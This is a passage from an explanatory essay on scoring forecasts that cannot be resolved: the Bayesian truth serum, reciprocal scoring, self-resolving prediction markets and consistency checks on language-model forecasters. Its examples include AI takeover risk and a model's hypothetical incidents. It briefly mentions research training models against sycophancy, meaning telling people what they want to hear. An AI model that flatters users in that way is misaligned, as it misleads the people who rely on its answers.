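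Bettors can get around this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This rewards a pessimist who turns out to be right, but the other bettor has to trust him to repay. It also works badly for small risks, because the pessimist has to repay almost as much as he received.

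A question about 2100 has a milder version of the problem. Somebody can check the answer then, but most of today's forecasters will be dead, and a score in 2100 won't motivate many of them now. The question is hard to resolve only because of the wait. Question writers can ask about earlier warning signs, though it is often unclear how much these reveal about the final outcome.

All three difficulties can affect the same question. *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how much the risk of an AI takeover by 2123 changes if AI can automate all cognitive work by 2040 rather than by 2065. Only one of these histories can happen, the deadline is almost a century away, and after a takeover nobody may be left to score the forecasts.

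### The Bayesian truth serum

Researchers have proposed several ways to score answers without an outcome. Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. As *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains, it gives each person two scores, one for their own answer and one for predicting everybody else's:

1. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer.
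2. The organiser calculates x_k, the share that chose answer k, and y_k, the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean).
3. Everyone who chose k gets an information score of log(x_k / y_k). This is positive if the answer was more common than people predicted.
4. Each person also gets a prediction score of Σ x_k log(p_k / x_k), where p_k is that person's own prediction for answer k. A perfect prediction scores 0, and anything else scores less.
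5. The total is the information score plus the prediction score multiplied by a fixed positive weight.

Suppose 100 experts answer whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a serious incident within a month of release. Forty say Yes, but every expert predicted that 25 would. Those who said Yes get an information score of log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who said No get log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everyone gets a prediction score of about −0.05.

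Honest answers have a better expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who suspects that there would have been an incident will expect other experts to share the suspicion, and so expects Yes to be more common than the group predicts. For that expert, answering Yes has a better expected score than answering No, provided the others are honest too. Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members had the same beliefs before they got their own information.

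According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each opinion is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. The second case seems likely with AI experts. One might say No because the model is harmless, and another because OpenAI would have stopped it in time. Dishonesty can also be a stable outcome, because people who expect everyone else to answer dishonestly may do better by doing the same.

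Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Morgan Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. This is encouraging, but honest answers can still be wrong.

Recent work applies similar ideas to language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model predicts a second model's answer with and without seeing a third model's answer. The third model's answer is more informative if it improves the prediction. If it raises the probability given to the second model's actual answer from 20% to 40%, the gain is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum to train models not to tell people what they want to hear. Both projects use the scores to make models more truthful, and it is easier to test whether that worked than whether a panel is right about a release that never happened.

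### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues' method, reciprocal scoring, is simpler. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team, and the prize falls with the squared error:

prize = a − b(f − m)²

Here f is the person's forecast, m is the other team's median, and a and b are fixed amounts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

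But forecasters could just as well agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could win by all saying 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the work, and expect careful people to reach the same answer, they have to do the work too to win.

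A forecaster might also ignore something only she knows, because the other team won't have taken it into account. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could still secretly agree on their answers, so organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

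In their first experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the control group, a lottery chose the winners.

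| Group | People | Error of central forecast (median) | Error of whole range (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers are better. On the central forecasts, the Brier and reciprocal groups did about equally well, and both beat the control group. The Brier group did slightly better on the second measure (p = 0.03). But that measure favours narrow ranges, which the Brier group tended to give, so the difference may not mean much.

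This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match experts as to match reality. It is weaker evidence about two teams scored only against each other, because the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for accuracy prizes, which tied their forecasts to real outcomes. That isn't possible for a question that never resolves.

The second experiment used two teams, each with a dozen forecasters who had done well in earlier tournaments. Over two weeks in summer 2020, they estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020.

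Nobody can check that number, but the forecasters also predicted the total deaths in 2020 under existing policies. Their median was 280,000, and the actual total was about 379,000. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

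### Self-resolving markets

A prediction market normally pays out on an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays out on its own final forecast:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts and changes the current one.
2. After every trader, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
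3. The last few traders, k of them, get a flat fee.
4. Everybody else is paid according to whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

If the final forecast for Yes is r, and a trader changed the forecast from q₀ to q₁, the payment is

r log(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

For example, a trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the market closes at 80%, but loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%.

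The gap of k traders deters lying. A trader paid according to the next forecast could profit by misleading the next person. If at least k others with their own information trade in between, they mostly cancel out the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the lie's maximum influence shrinks in proportion to (1 − δ)^k, where δ measures how informative each trader's information is. If δ is 0.1, it takes 44 traders to reduce this factor to 1%.

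The proof assumes that the traders are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent given the true answer. The last assumption is doubtful because AI forecasters often read the same test results and blog posts. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything, which is better than methods that reward people for agreeing on a meaningless answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments for future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications were taking too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the market's accuracy doesn't show that a self-resolving market works.

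*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and using that evidence to settle the market. This could help with questions that are only hard to resolve, such as how well a language model does a certain job. The evidence still needs checking, and the paper calls scoring people against each other unsuitable for this. It suggests using a language model as a judge, with traders risking money on some claims.

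### Consistency checks

Forecasts on related questions can also be checked against each other, even if they all come from one person. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that OpenAI will release GPT-6.1 Astra in 2027, a 50% chance of a serious incident if it does, and a 30% chance of both. The first two forecasts imply 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% for both, so the 30% is inconsistent with them.

A bettor could make a certain profit from this if the forecaster accepted bets at these odds:

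1. Sell the forecaster a $1 bet on "both" for 30 cents.
2. Buy a 50-cent bet on the release for 20 cents.
3. Agree to use the 50 cents, if there is a release, to buy a $1 bet on an incident.

If both happen, the bettor wins $1 and pays it to the forecaster. Otherwise nobody owes anything more. The bettor keeps 10 cents either way.

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed betting profits to measure how serious such failures are. If a model gives p to an event and n to its opposite, the measure is

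V = −2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

The measure is zero when p and n, the probabilities given to a statement and its negation, add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, while 89% and 1% score about 0.06, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which is useful for questions about extinction, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

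Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models with different prompts, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions covering ten kinds of consistency check. They also calculated the models' Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. The more consistent models were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were poor indicators of accuracy.

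The correlation between consistency and accuracy doesn't show that making a model more consistent makes it more accurate, since a better model may simply be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the models did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks or on accuracy. The team has released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

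*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple corrections can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose a model gives 90% to an event and 50% to its opposite. The nearest consistent pair is 70% and 30%. If the event happens, the average Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09, but the score for the first forecast worsens from 0.01 to 0.09. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second language model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling them, and report that this improved both consistency and accuracy.

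### When everybody shares the same mistake

All of these methods can give good scores to forecasters who are wrong. For example, if GPT-6.1 Astra would have had a 20% chance of causing a serious incident, but nearly all forecasters say 1% because they read the same reassuring report, they can still score well.

Under reciprocal scoring, two teams that both say 1% get the maximum prize, and a member who has found a flaw in the report loses money by saying 20%. In a self-resolving market, a trader who raises the forecast from 1% to 20% loses about 0.18 if later traders move it back. Consistency checks don't catch the mistake either, because a forecaster can easily make related forecasts consistent with the 1%.

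Dissenters do a little better under the truth serum. If three of 100 people say there would have been an incident, and everybody predicted that only one would say so, those three get an information score of log 3, or about 1.1. But they get this score because their opinion is more common than predicted, and they would have got it even if the report had been right.

The COVID-19 forecasts show that good forecasters can share a mistake. The scoring method may not have caused the mistake, since the forecast of 280,000 deaths was close to other projections at the time, and no scoring method can provide knowledge that nobody has. But a Brier score would at least have exposed the error afterwards.

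Some methods can find the truth even when the majority is wrong. Suppose you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expect others to answer. Many will wrongly say Yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg often know that others get this wrong, so they predict many Yes answers. No is then more common than the group predicted, which suggests it is correct. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) uses people's predictions about each other in a similar way to work out the true answer, then scores everyone else against it. This requires that some people have the right information and that people report their predictions honestly.

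Karger and colleagues rely more on choosing good forecasters. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for extinction risks, alongside ordinary scoring on questions that do resolve. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future, distinguishing a skilled forecaster from a lucky one takes about 100 resolved questions, though comparing people's forecasts with each other may identify skill sooner.

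This defence works only if people who forecast oil prices well also forecast extinction well. The 2022 tournament on existential risk gives little support for that assumption, because accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of the long-term risks. A good record is still a reason to prefer one panel to another, especially on questions similar to those it got right. For example, it is a much better reason to trust a panel on what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in its first month than on whether humans will survive until 2100.
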